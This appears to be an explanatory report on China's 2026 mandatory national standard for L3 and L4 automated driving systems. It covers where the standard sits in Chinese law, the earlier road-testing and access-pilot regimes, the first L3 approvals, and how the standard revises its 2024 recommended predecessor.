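# China's 2026 mandatory standard for L3 and L4 automated driving and its place in the country's vehicle regulation

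## What is the 2026 standard, and what kind of rule is it?

GB 44721-2026 is a Chinese national standard for cars, buses and lorries that can drive themselves for at least part of a journey. Its English title is *Intelligent and connected vehicle – Safety requirements for automated driving system*. "Intelligent connected vehicle" is the Chinese regulatory term for a vehicle with driving automation, network connections or both, and an automated driving system is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task. China has had a voluntary standard on the subject since 2024, and the 2026 standard is the first mandatory one on the safety of these systems. A separate mandatory standard for the data recorders in these vehicles, GB 44497-2024, has applied since January 2026. The authorities issued the 2026 standard on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

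The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which approves vehicle models for production and sale, organised the drafting. According to its announcement, published in full in Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), work began in 2025 in the national automotive standardization committee. *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a notice from SESEC, the European standards office in China, identifies the drafting body as that committee's subcommittee for intelligent and connected vehicles, SAC/TC114/SC34. MIIT released the draft for approval for further comment on 16 June 2026, according to SMM's *MIIT Seeks Public Input on Draft National Standards* (2026). The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approved it six weeks later.

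This split between a ministry that drafts and an authority that approves is normal under Article 10 of the Standardization Law, the NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国标准化法* (2017). The ministry in charge of a field proposes a mandatory standard, drafts it, consults on it and arranges the technical review. The standardization authority accepts the project and numbers the text. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves the standard or delegates the approval.

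MIIT announced the standard on 4 August, and Xinhua reported it the same day (Tang and Zhou, 2026, *自动驾驶系统安全要求国家标准发布*). Article 37 of SAMR's *强制性国家标准管理办法* (2020), the measures that govern mandatory national standards, requires the authorities to put the text online free of charge within twenty days of issue, which in this case meant by 19 August. The text was available by 1 September, when TechNode published *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026).

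The standard applies to category M (passenger) and category N (goods) vehicles with a Level 3 or Level 4 system. It does not cover automated parking, for which MIIT is preparing a separate mandatory standard. MIIT opened a consultation on that draft on 20 October 2026, with comments due by 19 December. Level 2 systems have their own mandatory standard, GB 47955-2026.

### The levels, on one motorway journey

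The levels come from SAMR's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), numbered GB/T 40429-2021 and in force since 1 March 2022. Before then, according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022), Chinese carmakers described what their cars could do in various ways, many of them misleading. The taxonomy has six levels, from 0 to 5, and the OECD describes it as aligned with the international scheme of the standards bodies ISO and SAE. The levels differ mainly in who performs the driving task, which includes the second-by-second work of steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it, but not choosing the destination.

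Suppose a woman joins a motorway for a two-hour trip and switches on the automated driving system. Halfway through, roadworks close a lane and the painted markings disappear.

An L2 system keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead, but the person at the wheel is still the driver and must watch the road throughout. If a lorry drops a plank and the car does not slow down, the driver is responsible for braking. The driver is also responsible for steering through roadworks. Because the driver keeps these responsibilities, Levels 0 to 2 all count as driver assistance.

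An L3 system performs the whole driving task while the car stays within its design operating conditions, which are the roads, weather, speeds, and vehicle and user states for which the maker designed the system. A maker might limit the system to motorways in dry weather with the user's seat belt fastened. If these conditions exclude roadworks, the system issues a takeover request as the car approaches them, and the user must resume driving. If the user does not respond, the system carries out a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a safe state. Under the ISO and SAE definition, which FAME's *Level 3* (2025) reproduces for a European glossary, the user must also respond to failures elsewhere in the vehicle that affect the driving, such as a broken suspension part.

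With an L4 system she could be asleep on the back seat. The car either drives through the roadworks or, if they are outside the conditions it is designed for, reaches a safe state without anyone taking over. Sun Hang, one of the drafters of the 2026 standard, made the same distinction in Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026), saying that an L3 user must stay able to take over, while an L4 system does not rely on a driver in the car as a fallback. Level 5, which the 2026 standard does not cover, would remove the limits on where and when the system works.

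An automation level describes a driving function, so one car can have several levels. The same model may offer L3 on the motorway and L2 in town, and it is an ordinary car when these functions are switched off.

### Where a standard sits among Chinese rules

China ranks its written rules by who makes them. National laws stand directly below the Constitution, and State Council regulations stand below the laws. Ministry rules and the regulations of local people's congresses must conform to both. Administrative notices are weaker still. Ministries and city governments issue many of them, and much of what China has written about self-driving cars takes this form. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a notice generally may not create a permit, a penalty or a coercive measure of its own. This guide was compiled with the help of language models and describes itself as not authoritative,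 but it is the fullest English inventory of these instruments, and the examples below draw on it.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Example | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Road Traffic Safety Law | In force; a revision with nine articles on automated vehicles is a draft |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Insurance measures for automated vehicles, foreseen in Article 99 of that draft | Proposed only |
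| Ministry rule | A ministry, or a body such as SAMR | SAMR's measures on mandatory national standards | In force since June 2020 |
| Administrative notice | Ministries or local governments | The 2021 trial rules on road testing | In force |
| Local regulation | Provincial and city people's congresses | Chongqing's regulations on intelligent connected vehicles | In force since 1 November 2026 |
| Mandatory national standard | SAMR and SAC, on a ministry's draft | The 2026 standard | Issued; in force from 1 July 2027 |

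The legal scholars Chen and Liu (2024) argue in *Restore the True Face of Mandatory Standard* that mandatory standards, such as the 2026 standard in the last row of the table, are not law at all. They found no standards among the forms of law in the Legislation Law, the statute on how China makes its laws. SAC's rules on administrative documents exclude national standards as well. Chen and Liu also point to GB/T 1.1-2020, the drafting manual for Chinese standards, under which a standard should contain no clauses on legal liability, penalties or administrative measures. The 2026 standard can therefore specify what a car has to do when nobody answers a takeover request, but it cannot set a fine for a maker whose car fails to do so.

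Chinese courts have not always taken this view. In a plant-variety case decided in 2020, the Supreme People's Court held that the mandatory clauses of a soybean standard had the effect of an administrative regulation. In 2008, the high court of Shanxi province declared a contract void because its terms on hospital waste water broke a mandatory discharge standard. Chen and Liu regard such rulings as errors, and their reading fits the Legislation Law better. The disagreement matters less to carmakers than it seems to, because on either view a statute requires compliance with mandatory standards.

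### GB and GB/T

That statute is the Standardization Law. Article 2 divides national standards into mandatory ones, prefixed GB, and recommended ones, prefixed GB/T. Everyone must implement mandatory standards, while the state only encourages the use of recommended ones. Article 25 prohibits making, selling, importing or providing a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. For exports, however, the contract determines the technical requirements under Article 26.

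Under a 1979 State Council regulation, every approved standard counted as a technical regulation that all enterprises had to follow. Chen and Liu recount that the legislature divided standards into the two classes in 1988 and limited the mandatory class to national standards in 2017, although other statutes keep some mandatory local standards in fields such as food safety and the environment. Article 10 now reserves mandatory standards for requirements that protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or that meet the basic needs of economic and social management. A system that steers a lorry at motorway speed clearly falls under the protection of health, life and property.

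SAMR's 2020 measures add conditions that make a mandatory standard enforceable. Every technical requirement must be compulsory and verifiable (Article 19), which ended an older practice of mixing compulsory and optional clauses in one text, as the soybean standard did. A designated authority must supervise the standard and be able to act against breaches under an existing law, regulation or ministry rule (Article 8). SESEC expects MIIT to enforce the 2026 standard through its approval of vehicle models. If a clause is unclear, the standardization authority can issue an interpretation with the same force as the standard (Article 41).

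SESEC also says the 2026 standard reinforces the liability of enterprises. It does so only indirectly, because liability for a car that fails the standard arises under Articles 36 and 37 of the Standardization Law and the statutes they refer to, such as the Product Quality Law.

### How a recommended standard can bind

A company can be legally required to follow a standard even if its number contains "/T", which marks it as recommended. Chen and Liu give the example of information security rules that the police ministry and other departments issued in 2007. One article directed operators of information systems to build their protections in line with a list of standards, most of them recommended. Once the article took effect, operators had a legal duty to use those standards, although the text of the standards and the "/T" in their numbers had not changed.

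A permit can have the same effect. Suppose a city gives test plates only to cars that have passed the track tests in GB/T 41798, a recommended standard for testing automated driving functions. A company can then disregard the standard only if it doesn't test in that city. If every city with useful roads sets the same condition, companies have little practical choice but to meet it.

Mandatory standards also rely on recommended ones. MIIT's announcement in Legal Daily lists three that outside laboratories will use to check systems against the 2026 standard: GB/T 41798 for the test track, GB/T 44719 for public roads and GB/T 47025 for simulation. The 2026 standard's scope also depends on a recommended standard, GB/T 40429, which is the source of the terms L3 and L4.

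A company can also bind itself to a standard by declaring that it follows it. Article 27 of the Standardization Law requires enterprises to publish the numbers of the standards they follow, and their products must then meet them. The predecessor of the 2026 standard, GB/T 44721-2024, already covered M and N vehicles. Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024) lists among its subjects the driving task, what happens when the system can no longer perform it, and the interaction between system and user. Makers had to meet this earlier standard only if they declared that they followed it, or if a permit or notice required it. From 1 July 2027, every L3 and L4 vehicle within the scope of the 2026 standard must comply with the new standard, whether or not its maker has declared that it follows it.

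### Who controls the model, the road and the fare

MIIT regulates the vehicle as a product. Its approval of a model for production and sale, which this report calls product access, is China's counterpart of European type approval. The Ministry of Public Security (MPS), the police ministry, regulates road traffic, which covers registration and plates, traffic violations and crash investigations. The Ministry of Transport (MOT) is responsible for commercial carriage, which includes robotaxis and driverless freight lorries but not private cars.

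The same division appears in the cities. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's draft local rules for 2026, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, make the bureau responsible for checking that a vehicle appears in MIIT's published approvals. The city's transport bureau handles trial commercial operation, and its traffic police issue temporary plates and deal with crashes. Xiamen bases this arrangement on the national testing rules of 2021, an administrative notice.

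Each ministry also drafts standards for its own field. The police ministry organised the drafting of GB 7258-2026, the general safety standard for motor vehicles on the road. SAMR and SAC issued it on 27 August 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as the 2026 standard. An L3 car will have to satisfy both. The draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law would give the police ministry a larger role in MIIT's field by having it lead safety-risk assessments of automated driving functions, but the draft has had only its first reading, in August 2026.

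A technical standard sets requirements for a product, but it takes over none of these powers to license models, open roads or assign blame. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) notes that MIIT gave conditional access to two L3 models in 2025, when work on the mandatory standard had only begun. A model that meets every clause on 1 July 2027 will still need MIIT's approval before anyone may sell it. Its owner will still need plates from the police and, to carry paying passengers, permission from the transport authorities. If the car injures a cyclist, a court will decide compensation under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, as the Supreme People's Court instructed the lower courts in September 2026.

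## How did self-driving cars get onto Chinese roads before the standard?

Companies have had two ways to put a self-driving car on a Chinese public road, and both remain in use in December 2026. Under road testing and demonstration, which city governments run within national rules, a company operates individual cars on temporary plates. Under product access, MIIT approves a model, which the maker may then produce and sell. Road testing has grown much faster than product access. In October 2026 Guo Shougang, who heads the MIIT department responsible for vehicles, said that more than 20,000 test plates had been issued, according to Economic Information Daily's *L3准入试点扩容 多要素推动自动驾驶商业化落地* (2026). He reported L3 approvals for only two models, one from each of two carmakers.

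### Road testing and demonstration

MIIT, the police ministry and the transport ministry issued the first national rules on road testing in April 2018, a few months after Beijing had published its own. Under the national rules, an independent laboratory first tested each car on a closed track. The local authorities then issued a test notice for particular roads, and the traffic police issued a temporary plate. A safety officer, a trained person who could take over at any moment, sat in the driver's seat throughout the road test. The car could not carry people or goods unconnected with the test.

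In July 2021 the three ministries replaced these rules with new trial rules, which took effect that September and still apply. The new rules opened motorways to testing and replaced the test notice with a safety self-declaration, which the company writes and the local authorities confirm. They also created a stage called demonstration application, in which the car carries people or goods on a trial basis.

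Cities set the detailed requirements, and the draft rules of the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology are a fair example. The company must insure each car for at least 5 million yuan, or provide a guarantee for the same sum, and drive it for at least 200 km on a test site. The safety officer must be able to switch to manual control in any situation, and the car must store data from at least the 90 seconds before a crash or failure. The self-declaration identifies the car by its vehicle identification number and lists the safety officer, the roads and the tests. The declaration is normally valid for no more than 18 months, and the temporary plate is valid only for the roads it lists.

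Xiamen's safety officers need three years' driving experience, no record of drink-driving and 50 hours of training. They must watch the road from inside the car the whole time.

Before a car may carry people or goods, it must have driven in automated mode for at least 240 hours or 1,000 km on the roads where it will do so, with no traffic violations and no crashes for which its side was responsible. Jiangmen, a city in Guangdong, sets the same threshold, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, applies the figures one step later, when a car moves from demonstration to paid service.

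The two figures are alternatives, and the distance is easier to reach. At an average of 40 km/h, a car covers 1,000 km in 25 hours, about a tenth of the 240 hours. Meeting the threshold shows that a car can cope with a particular set of streets on ordinary days, but it shows very little about serious crashes, which are far too rare to turn up in 1,000 km.

Some cities have since allowed companies to move the safety officer out of the car. Shanghai's measures of October 2026 require one remote safety officer for each L4 car that has nobody on board to supervise it, though with special approval one officer can cover three cars. Driverless taxi services developed through this route.

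By the end of 2023, cities had opened more than 22,000 km of roads and issued more than 5,200 plates, and test cars had driven 88 million km, according to an official explanation in China Electronics News. By October 2026, the totals were 57,000 km of roads and 220 million km driven, according to Guo, and the number of plates had nearly quadrupled.

### Why a test plate could not lead to a sale

Driving those kilometres did not give a company the right to sell a car. A test plate covers one vehicle for a limited time, whereas product access covers every vehicle a maker builds to an approved design.

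The conditions for a test plate suit prototypes. Xiamen's draft admits only cars that have never had a normal registration, and the company has three working days to return the plate when the test period ends. The draft waives durability tests and accepts models missing from MIIT's catalogue if the company can produce a factory certificate and a laboratory report. If the automated driving function prevents a car from passing another mandatory inspection item, the company may instead show that the car is no less safe. These concessions are reasonable for a few cars under constant supervision, but they don't show whether the maker can build ten thousand identical cars or keep track of them after they are sold.

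Selling the car would also be illegal. Under Article 103 of the Road Traffic Safety Law, a company that makes or sells vehicles without approval of the model faces confiscation of the vehicles and a fine of three to five times their value. Even a company with an excellent record from years of testing could not sell the car to private buyers without that approval.

Some city rules now make the connection explicit. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Article 14 of the Shanghai measures requires vehicles in commercial operation to be in MIIT's catalogue. Shenzhen is a partial exception because its legislation provides for a local catalogue of vehicles that may be registered and used within the city.

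### The ordinary approval of a model

MIIT's measures on the access of road vehicle makers and products date from November 2018 and have been in force since June 2019. They require approval first of the maker and then of each model. The maker has to show that it can design vehicles, build them consistently and support them after sale. For each model, a testing institution checks the vehicle against the applicable standards and MIIT carries out a technical review. MIIT lists approved makers and models in a catalogue, which it updates in batches. The maker issues a conformity certificate with each car, and the owner presents it to the police when registering the car.

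This system had no way to assess a car that drives itself. Its standards were written for cars with human drivers and covered matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection.

Article 24 of the measures provides a way round such gaps. A maker that cannot meet an access condition because of a new technology, process or material may apply for an exemption. MIIT assesses the case and may limit any approval to a certain period or area. MIIT could therefore have approved an L3 car this way from 2019 onwards, but the article contains no criteria for deciding whether an automated driving system is safe.

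In July 2021, MIIT set out some criteria in an administrative notice, its opinions on strengthening access management for intelligent connected vehicles. An automated driving system must detect its own failures, detect when it is leaving its design operating conditions, bring the car to a state of minimal risk, and show the user what it is doing. The car must record data on crashes and on the system's operation, and the maker must test the system in simulation, on a track and on public roads.

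The opinions also prohibit makers from adding or updating automated driving functions through software downloads without approval. Otherwise, a maker could have obtained access for an L2 car with plenty of sensors, sold it, and switched on L3 later.

Makers still had no procedure for proving that their cars met these requirements. MIIT and the police ministry proposed one, an access pilot, on 2 November 2022, as China Daily's *两部门:拟开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点 Fresh guideline highlights autonomous vehicle tests* (2022) reported. Their consultation draft (2022) presented the pilot as a way to carry out the 2021 opinions and to gather experience for future laws and technical standards.

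### The access pilot, from application to exit

The final notice followed on 17 November 2023. By then the housing and transport ministries had joined, and the four ministries attached a detailed guide, *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）* (2023). The pilot covers cars, buses and lorries with L3 or L4 systems that are ready for mass production.

A maker must apply in a consortium with an operator, the company that will run the vehicles, and the two sign an agreement dividing their responsibilities. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*, a commentary by the law firm Han Kun, thought that robotaxi companies, ride-hailing platforms and developers of self-driving technology could in theory act as operators. The government of the city where the vehicles will run must agree to the application. The provincial industry department then reviews it with the police and other departments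 and recommends it to MIIT. The four ministries choose among the candidates with the help of experts.

Chongqing set out its part in the pilot in *重庆市智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点管理办法（试行）* (2023). An expert committee has five working days to do a first check of the documents, and a working group of six city departments has another fifteen for its review. The city issued these rules on 23 December 2023, three days after the first national round of applications closed. The application form has spaces for the number of vehicles the maker plans to deploy in 2023, 2024 and 2025, so the city evidently expected a quick start.

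The pilot guide covers the maker's capability before the car itself. The maker needs a dedicated design organisation and full-time teams for several kinds of safety work. These include functional safety, which deals with faults such as a failed steering motor, and the safety of the intended functionality, which deals with inadequate design, such as a camera system that works as designed but misreads a wet road. The maker must also run a platform to monitor its vehicles after they leave the factory, and must send the authorities monthly and annual reports, as well as an immediate analysis of any collision or near-collision connected with automated driving.

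The maker writes a plan for testing and safety assessment, which MIIT and the police ministry must confirm. Simulation must cover normal, hazardous and extreme situations, and the maker must show that the simulator is reliable, for instance by comparing its results with those from the track and the road. The car must pass its track tests before it goes on public roads. The maker may not change the automated driving hardware or software during the tests, because the earlier results would then be for a different system. Provincial and city authorities supervise the work. A technical body commissioned by MIIT evaluates the plan, the tests and the results, and a technical body of the traffic police evaluates the parts that concern safe operation on the road.

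Only a maker that has passed this assessment may apply for product access. The application then goes through the usual acceptance, review and public notice. If MIIT grants the model conditional approval, it publishes the restrictions with the approval, including the period and area in which the approval is valid. These are the two kinds of restriction that Article 24 of the 2018 measures allows.

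**Limited road use.** The operator registers the vehicles with the police but may not transfer or mortgage them during the pilot. Nobody else may use them, so private buyers cannot take part. The maker and operator must restrict the system to the designated roads by technical means such as geofencing, which ties a function to a mapped area. The operator must buy at least 5 million yuan of accident liability insurance per vehicle on top of the compulsory cover. Each vehicle must carry conspicuous markings, and it may not serve as a school bus or carry dangerous goods while the system is driving. MIIT must approve any update to the automated driving software.

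The rule on safety officers is the most restrictive. The guide requires a safety officer employed by the operator to sit in the driver's seat and monitor the vehicle and its surroundings while the system is active. The officer must act when the system requests a takeover or when they notice that conditions are unsuitable. Staff in a control room also watch the vehicle remotely. The main attraction of L3 is that the user can stop watching the road, which the pilot does not allow. In this respect the pilot is stricter than the testing rules of cities such as Shanghai, where an L4 test car may run with nobody in it, but vehicles must pass a much longer examination before they can join the pilot.

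**Suspension and exit.** The police may report a vehicle to the city authorities if its system causes three violations that each carry at least three penalty points, or two crashes for which the vehicle's side bears equal or greater responsibility. If the authorities then find a safety hazard, the maker and operator must stop using that version of the system on all vehicles of that model. They can resume using it only after the maker has corrected the problem and the authorities have confirmed the correction. Failures to protect data or to build cars consistently can also lead to a suspension.

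A consortium must leave the pilot if it cannot remove a hazard in the system, conceals information or submits false documents. It must also leave if the system causes a crash that kills one person or seriously injures three, and the vehicle's side bears the main or full responsibility. The maker then switches off the automated driving function, and the operator changes or cancels the registration.

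These thresholds are unusually concrete, but the guide's requirements for the driving itself are much vaguer. It calls for "reasonable" strategies and the absence of unreasonable risk. It also requires the maker to tell users how much time they will have to take over, but sets no minimum for that time.

### Nine consortia, June 2024

The four ministries announced the first participants on 4 June 2024. *China Approves First Batch of Advanced Autonomous Driving Licenses* (Dou, 2024) lists nine makers: BAIC BluePark Magna, BYD, Changan, FAW, GAC, Nio, SAIC Motor, SAIC Hongyan and Yutong Bus. Seven make cars, SAIC Hongyan makes heavy lorries and Yutong makes buses. The vehicles were to run in seven cities, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

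All nine consortia came from the round that had closed in December 2023. Two stockbroking analysts, Cui and Wanyan (2024), report in *试点联合体出炉 智能网联再加速* that the ministries followed the experts' overall opinion and also considered the type of vehicle, the city, the functions in the application and the maker's experience of road testing. In its notice on pilot road sections (2024), Chongqing, where Changan is based, designated ten ordinary city roads totalling 36.57 km and seven urban expressways totalling 88.94 km.

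Many reports overstated what the makers had received. Dou wrote that they had received licences to drive at L3 and L4 in the seven cities. Hope (2024), in *China Approves Advanced Self-Driving Tests for 9 Automakers*, described the selection as permission to test. Wallstreetcn's *MIIT* (2024) reported the ministry's warning that the selection was neither a licence nor permission to test. The ministry divided the pilot into five stages: application, product access, road use, suspension and exit, and evaluation and adjustment. The nine makers had completed the first stage and could not yet sell a model or drive it under the pilot.

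### Two approvals, December 2025

MIIT granted its first approvals eighteen months later, on 15 December 2025. It gave conditional access to two electric saloons with L3 systems, the Changan Deepal SL03 and the Arcfox Alpha S, the latter made by a BAIC group company. *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* (Ma, 2025) reports that both applications had gone through acceptance, technical review and public notice, as the access rules require. The Taiwanese financial news site cnyes gives the conditions.

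| | Changan Deepal SL03 | Arcfox Alpha S |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | SC7000AAARBEV | BJ7001A61NBEV |
| Permitted L3 driving | In congested traffic, within a single lane | Within a single lane |
| Speed cap | 50 km/h | 80 km/h |
| City | Chongqing | Beijing |
| Roads | Designated sections, including the Inner Ring Expressway and Yudu Avenue | Designated sections, including the Jingtai, Airport North Line and Daxing Airport expressways |
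| Operator | Chongqing Changan Chelian Technology | Beijing Chuxing Automobile Service |

The conditions that cnyes reproduces limit the Changan, but not the Arcfox, to congested traffic, although Wu (2025), in *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*, describes both systems as designed for congestion. The Changan can follow a slow queue along an expressway. The Arcfox can also drive in flowing traffic at up to 80 km/h, but it cannot change lanes to overtake.

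Sun Hang, chief engineer of the China Automotive Standardization Research Institute, told Xinhua (Tang and Zhou 2025) that MIIT had confined the function to typical, low-risk situations to start small. Qu Guochun, who directs MIIT's equipment industry development centre, told Xinhua that the assessment had covered the makers' capabilities, the safety of their development processes and the test results.

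Beijing issued L3 plates to three Arcfox cars on 23 December. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates* (2025) presents this as the move from testing and demonstration to official mass production, which overstates what plates for three cars represent. There was a real legal change, however. Luo's *China Grants Road Access to First Batch of L3 Automated Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that these permits differ from those of the earlier road-testing programmes. MIIT had approved the two models as products, although the conditions of the pilot kept them from private owners.

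Under the pilot guide, when the vehicle's side owes compensation beyond the insurance, the operator pays it and can then recover the money from others at fault. Cnyes reports that responsibility for a crash would now pass from the driver to the maker and its suppliers, but this is the site's own interpretation and differs from the guide.

### What happened in 2026

Guo gave the latest official account on 22 October 2026, at a conference on intelligent connected vehicles. He said that work on a second batch of access pilots was under way and that MIIT would continue to monitor the vehicles on the road. According to Economic Information Daily, he named only Changan and BAIC as approved makers. Its report mentions no refusal, suspension or exit. It gives totals for road testing but no figures for the L3 cars, such as how far they have driven or how often they have issued takeover requests.

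Progress has been slower than the government planned. In February 2020 eleven ministries and agencies published a strategy that, according to Duan and colleagues, aimed for large-scale production of L3 cars by 2025. At the end of 2025, two models could drive themselves, each in a single lane on selected roads in one city. According to Guo, seven of the nine makers selected in June 2024 still had no approval more than two years later.

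### What the drafters could learn from the pilot

The pilot was meant to supply experience for technical standards, and it clearly influenced the 2026 standard. Both first cover the maker's organisation and how it manages safety over the vehicle's life, then the system itself, and both combine simulation, track tests and road tests. If a system relied on a safety officer, the 2023 guide required it to check whether that person was fit to take over. Cheng reports that the 2026 standard requires L3 systems to monitor the user in the same way. Both also require makers to explain the system's limits to users. The three kinds of test are older than the pilot and already appear in the 2021 opinions.

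The timing suggests that the drafters could learn more from the pilot about how to assess an automated driving system before approval than about how ordinary owners would use one. The ministries had been examining makers, test plans and test results since 2024. But MIIT released the draft for approval only six months after the first two models had received access, so the drafters can have had little evidence of how L3 cars behave in daily use. The evidence they did have came from vehicles with a professional at the wheel, so it could show little about how an ordinary owner responds to a takeover request after watching a film for forty minutes.

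The ministries still decided much case by case. Each maker proposed its own test plan, and the ministries judged whether it was sufficient. A maker outside the pilot could not tell from the guide what result would count as a pass. MIIT set the roads, the speed cap and the operator separately for each model. Duan and colleagues noted in December 2023 that the notice did not explain how the pilot related to existing demonstration projects, whether approvals would expire, or what would happen to the vehicles if they did.

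## Why did a recommended standard become a mandatory one?

China has had a national standard for automated driving systems since September 2024, but it was voluntary, and much of its wording was too open-ended for a laboratory to use in passing or failing a car. MIIT writes in its announcement of the 2026 standard, also carried by Inner Mongolia News (2026), that the mandatory text sets a uniform safety baseline for product access. Under the access pilot, the ministries had judged each manufacturer's test plan separately.

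MIIT attributes the timing to the industry's growth. The technology was advancing quickly, road testing had spread, and two L3 models had received conditional approval in 2025. In June 2026, Xinhua's *事关自动驾驶系统安全 相关国标进一步征求意见* (2026) added that the project was thought feasible because the industry was well developed, the technology was maturing, the expected costs and benefits were reasonable, and there was a solid base of research. Neither text mentions an accident. The order in which the authorities worked explains more than these general reasons do.

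### The plan for a system of standards

MIIT and SAC issued their first guide to standards for intelligent connected vehicles at the end of 2017. gov.cn's *《国家车联网产业标准体系建设指南（智能网联汽车）（2017）》编制说明* (2017), which explains an earlier draft, reviews American, European and Japanese programmes going back to the 1980s and describes these vehicles as an important field of future international competition. The guide called for standards that could support driver assistance and low levels of automation by 2020, and high levels of automation by 2025, with the 2025 standards to include requirements and evaluation methods for automated driving in typical scenarios. MIIT later restated both targets in its explanation of a revised draft, *《国家车联网产业标准体系建设指南（智能网联汽车）（2022年版）》（征求意见稿）编制说明*. SAC also approved the subcommittee for intelligent and connected vehicles at the end of 2017, which later drafted the 2026 standard.

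The revised guide, published in 2023, had a more modest target for 2025: standards for combined driver assistance (L2 systems that steer and control speed at the same time) and for the general functions of automated driving. MIIT consulted on another edition in October and November 2026, and that edition is still a draft.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* dates the relevant recommended standards to between 2021 and 2026. The taxonomy of automation levels came first, in August 2021, and the later standards use its terms. GB/T 41798-2022 then set out how to test automated driving functions on a closed track, two years before any national standard described what an automated driving system as a whole should do. GB/T 44719, which covers tests on public roads, came out in the same year as the 2024 recommended standard.

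GB/T 45312-2025, issued in February 2025, gives makers a common way to describe design operating conditions. Without it, one maker's "motorway in good weather" might include light rain and another's might not. GB/T 47025-2026, issued on 28 January 2026, covers the simulation procedure and how to establish that the software tools are credible, so that makers can examine dangers too rare to encounter on the road.

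The 2026 standard relies on track, road and simulation tests together, and SAMR's rules require every clause of a mandatory standard to be verifiable. China had no national method for simulation tests until January 2026. MIIT released its draft of the 2026 standard on 12 February, fifteen days after the simulation standard came out. MIIT does not cite the earlier lack of a simulation method as a reason for the timing, but the mandatory standard could hardly have come much earlier without one. The supporting texts are still changing, and an amendment to the road-test standard is out for consultation with a proposed effective date of 1 July 2027, the day the 2026 standard takes effect.

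### What the 2024 standard contained

SAMR and SAC issued the recommended standard on 29 September 2024. It took effect the same day and remains current until 1 July 2027. Its drafters include Huawei, Baidu, Xpeng, Mercedes-Benz, BMW and a research centre of the police ministry, according to a list reposted in *GB/T 44721-2024 智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统通用技术要求* (天天值得买, 2026). The list also includes Sun Hang, who worked on the 2026 standard as well.

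The text opens with fourteen general requirements, which Code of China reproduces. The maker must define the design operating conditions, and the system must let the user activate it only under those conditions. While active, the system must perform the whole driving task, obey the traffic rules, behave as other road users can reasonably expect, and keep checking whether it has failed. It must not cause a reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. If a collision is inevitable, the system must try to reduce the harm, and after a collision it must normally stop the car.

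When a person takes the wheel, the system must respond promptly, but it may briefly hold back the response if the person's action, such as steering towards a lorry in the next lane, creates a critical risk of collision. It must also check that the wipers, demister and lights are in a suitable state for a human driver. A camera and radar may cope with a misted windscreen that a person could not see through.

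The standard also separates several reasons for a takeover. A planned takeover event can be foreseen, such as the approaching end of the roads the system is designed for, so the system can warn the user early. A severe system failure, such as the loss of the main computer, may leave far less time. A severe vehicle failure, such as a brake fault or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, also affects the human driver, so handing over control does not solve the problem.

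A later chapter covers instructions for users. One annex contains special safety requirements, and another matches the technical requirements to types of test.

Four of the recommended standard's fourteen general requirements call for "reasonable control strategies". They apply when users misuse the system, when equipment such as the wipers is not ready for a human driver, when a collision is inevitable, and when the car is leaving its design operating conditions. A design team can work with that wording, but two laboratories could reach opposite verdicts on the same car. MIIT therefore could not make the standard mandatory just by removing the "/T" that marks it as recommended.

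### What the 2026 standard changed

*MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026), from the legal information service LexisNexis, lists eighteen revisions in the draft that MIIT submitted for approval in June 2026. The table compares the main ones with the 2024 text, with details from MIIT's announcement and from a report on the draft by the news service Internet Info Agency (2026).

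| Subject | 2024 recommended standard | 2026 standard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | M and N vehicles with systems at Level 3 or above | M and N vehicles with L3 or L4 systems, but not automated parking | Narrowed |
| Driving task | The system performs the whole task without unreasonable risk | The same, and at least as safely as a qualified, attentive driver | Kept, with a benchmark |
| When the system cannot go on | A chapter on fallback | Rules on starting and carrying out the minimal-risk manoeuvre | Revised |
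| Differences between levels | General requirements for all systems | Specific requirements for L3 on motorways and urban expressways, and for L4 | Added |
| Interaction with the user | A chapter on interaction | Safe activation and exit, clear status signals, and monitoring of an L3 user's ability to take over | Revised |
| Information for users | A chapter on instructions | The system's level, abilities and limits, and the user's changes of role | Revised |
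| Maker's safety management | Assurance provisions | Safety policy, risk management, assurance and improvement from design to use, with an inspection | Revised; inspection added |
| Safety dossier | Special safety requirements in an annex | A structured argument with evidence, which inspectors examine | Revised; inspection added |
| Tests | An annex matching requirements to types of test | Confirmation tests by an outside laboratory | Revised |
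| Vehicle type | No criteria | Criteria for deciding whether two vehicles are of the same type | Added |

The title also changed, from "general technical requirements" to "safety requirements". According to TechNode, the final text covers remote assistance, and Internet Info Agency reports that an L4 system may not depend on it to perform the driving task.

The mandatory standard keeps the basic idea of the driving task, and most of its additions help an outsider check a car. For example, because MIIT approves cars by model, the standard includes criteria for whether a car with a new camera or new driving software still belongs to the approved model. According to Internet Info Agency, these criteria cover the software, sensors, automated functions, design operating conditions and strategy for the minimal-risk manoeuvre. The earlier standard had little need for them because it was voluntary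 and no approval depended on it.

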